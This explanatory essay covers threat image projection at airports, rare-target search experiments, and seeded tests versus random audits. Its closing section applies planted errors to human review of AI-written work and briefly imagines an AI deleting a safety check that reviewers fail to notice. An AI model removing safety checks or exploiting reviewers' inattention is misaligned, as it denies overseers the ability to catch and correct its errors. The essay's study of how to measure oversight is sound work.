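Airports use software called threat image projection. It takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and merges it with the image of a passenger's bag, adjusting the colour and brightness to match. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. It records each hit and miss.

Many countries require airports to use such a system. A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats they detect. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Earlier studies reported rates between about 80% and 90%.

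*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that differences in people's ability to find rare targets are partly predictable. Screeners who detect more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test, so their hit rates are useful for comparing them.

A fair comparison requires many images per person. Suppose a screener sees 30 projected threats a month and must detect at least 80% of them. A screener with a true hit rate of 88% would fail by chance in about 6% of months, and one with a true hit rate of 70% would pass in about 16%.

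### Whether planted threats improve detection

Planted threats may improve screeners' performance as well as measure it, because they make threats seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 pictures that all contained a target.

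In one of these experiments, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. The students' detection rate in the ordinary pictures rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, students did no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that planting made people look first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often but did not make them look at more of the picture, which may explain these results.

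Planting many images of handguns may do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar bomb, which is a serious limitation for airports. Becker and colleagues warn that real threats may look too varied for an airport to plant every kind often, but they also suggest that planting a varied set of weapons might make people more alert to weapons in general. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises an earlier experiment that gives some support for this idea. Frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a rare tool, but frequently showing them a water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

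Planting can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same number of readings. In one, two people read every image, and 4% of images contained a target. In the other, one person read each image, and the freed readings were used to add planted targets, so that 44% of images contained one. When the targets looked like tumours, the second method found more of them but produced more false alarms, with no clear improvement in sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe did not recommend it for a clinical trial. The experiment was small and used volunteers instead of radiologists.

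More false alarms may be acceptable at an airport, where an extra search takes a few minutes. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but false alarms were so rare in their experiments that a small increase would have been hard to detect.

Feedback can help or harm. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every picture whether they were right increased the prevalence effect, probably because it kept reminding them that there was usually nothing to find. Threat image projection should have the opposite effect because it gives feedback on planted threats. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, planted targets helped even without feedback, although feedback seemed to help further with the letter planted less often.

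Evidence from airports themselves is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not. But they note that US performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check how well the system works there.

### When screeners recognise the test

Screeners may learn to spot artificial images instead of threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. By their ratings, 24% of the images had visible faults, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the situation was unrealistic, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems.

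Such images probably inflate the hit rate. If screeners caught all of those 34%, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. The true effect may be smaller, because the raters knew each image contained an artificial threat and were looking for faults. It could also be larger, because they could report only the faults they consciously noticed.

Repetition is another problem, because regular staff could come to recognise the threat images used most often. The system at this airport used each image an average of about 376 times a year, though those appearances were spread over many screeners. A rising hit rate might therefore reflect better memory instead of better searching.

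Most of the unrealistic images involved loose items in a tray. Screeners found a problem in 65% of tray images, compared with 8% of images with the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the threats in bags, but keeping some in trays so that screeners keep checking trays carefully. Airports could also prepare complete images of bags with threats and check their quality in advance. This works only where screeners cannot compare the image with the bag on the belt, as in the remote screening rooms in Brussels and Bristol that Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* describes.

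An airport whose screeners spot most projected images may still fail to stop an attacker. Live Science reports that US airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal government test in 2015. That figure is not directly comparable with the European hit rate of 88%, because it may include items that never appeared on an X-ray screen, and the testers may have hidden their items more cleverly, as real attackers would also try to do.

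### Seeded tests and random audits

A seeded test examines the reviewer, whereas a random audit examines the system's decisions.

| | Seeded test | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The reviewer's catch rate | How often decisions are wrong |
| Errors it covers | Kinds that someone thought to plant | Any kind that the auditor can recognise |
| How the organisation knows the truth | It planted the error | An auditor judges the case |
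| Main weakness | Real errors may be harder to spot | Auditors miss errors too, especially rare ones |

Random audits are nearly useless for extremely rare threats. If an airport searched 10,000 random bags that screeners had cleared and found no bombs, it could conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about one cleared bag in 3,300 contained one. A seeded test can measure the catch rate within weeks because the airport decides how many threats to plant, but it cannot show what real attackers are trying to bring through.

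In the grants office, errors are common enough for a random audit to work. But an auditor who opens 300 low-scrutiny files in an ordinary year will find at most about three errors, and so may become less alert for the same reason as a screener. Combining the audit with a seeded test helps measure this problem and may reduce it.

Suppose the office mixes 30 files with planted errors into 300 randomly chosen ones. The auditor, who does not know which files are which, finds 21 of the planted errors and six real ones. This gives a catch rate of 70% and an observed error rate of 2%. Since the observed rate is the true rate times the catch rate, the office can estimate the true rate as

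2% / 0.7 ≈ 2.9%

That is about 200 errors among the 7,000 decisions, instead of 140. The correction matters because opening every file becomes worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 2%. The estimate is still rough because, with only six real errors, the observed rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%. Auditing more files would therefore improve the estimate more than planting more errors would.

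About one file in eight now contains an error, instead of one in 35, which should make the auditor more alert. The higher rate may also lead to more false alarms, but a second person can re-examine the few files the auditor faults. The 70% catch rate applies only to this audit. To learn how many errors caseworkers catch in their daily work, the office would have to plant errors sparingly in that work, as Evans and colleagues did at the hospital.

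The correction also assumes that the auditor catches real errors as often as planted ones. This assumption can be far off, and Ghanem's ratio of the miss rate on real errors to the miss rate on planted ones shows how much that matters. The auditor in this example missed 30% of the planted errors.

| Ratio | Share of real errors missed | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.9% |
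| 2 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 20% |

The office cannot work out the ratio from the audit, because nobody knows how many real errors the auditor missed. It would need real errors found in some other way, such as through complaints or a later investigation. It could put some of these in the test files, with the names changed.

Similarly, some of the mammograms that Evans and colleagues planted came from women whose cancer had been visible a year or two before diagnosis, but whose radiologist had called the scan normal. These cases are a harder and more realistic test than an image of a gun on top of a purse, but they still leave out errors that nobody has discovered.

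### Planting errors in AI-written work

Several proposals from 2026, including the one by Mitchell and colleagues, would apply the same idea to people who review the work of AI systems. Ghanem's scheme for software security would track how many planted errors each reviewer finds in ordinary work and periodically test how many they find without AI help. If only the first number falls, the likely cause is inattention or too much trust in the AI, but if both fall, the reviewer may be losing the ability to find errors.

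Ghanem would calculate the ratio separately for each type of error and recalculate it whenever the AI model changes. A reviewer may be good at noticing an AI's mistakes in handling memory, for example, but, like the AI, overlook mistakes about who should have access to what. In software, automatic tools can find some of the AI's own mistakes, which gives the organisation real errors to compare with the planted ones. These tools are less useful for finding mistakes that depend on what the program was supposed to do.

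The scheme also requires reviewers to have enough time to examine each case. Ghanem argues that when there are too many actions to examine, having a reviewer approve every one catches fewer errors than letting the AI act within strict, reversible limits and auditing a sample afterwards. This is plausible because Anthropic's testers rejected so few dangerous commands, but Ghanem presents a framework and hypotheses and does not report a trial of the scheme.

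The experiments on rare targets suggest that which errors a company plants will matter as much as how many. If it plants mostly coding mistakes that expose passwords, its reviewers may become very good at finding them. Their recorded catch rate would rise, but they might be no better at noticing that the AI had deleted a safety check.
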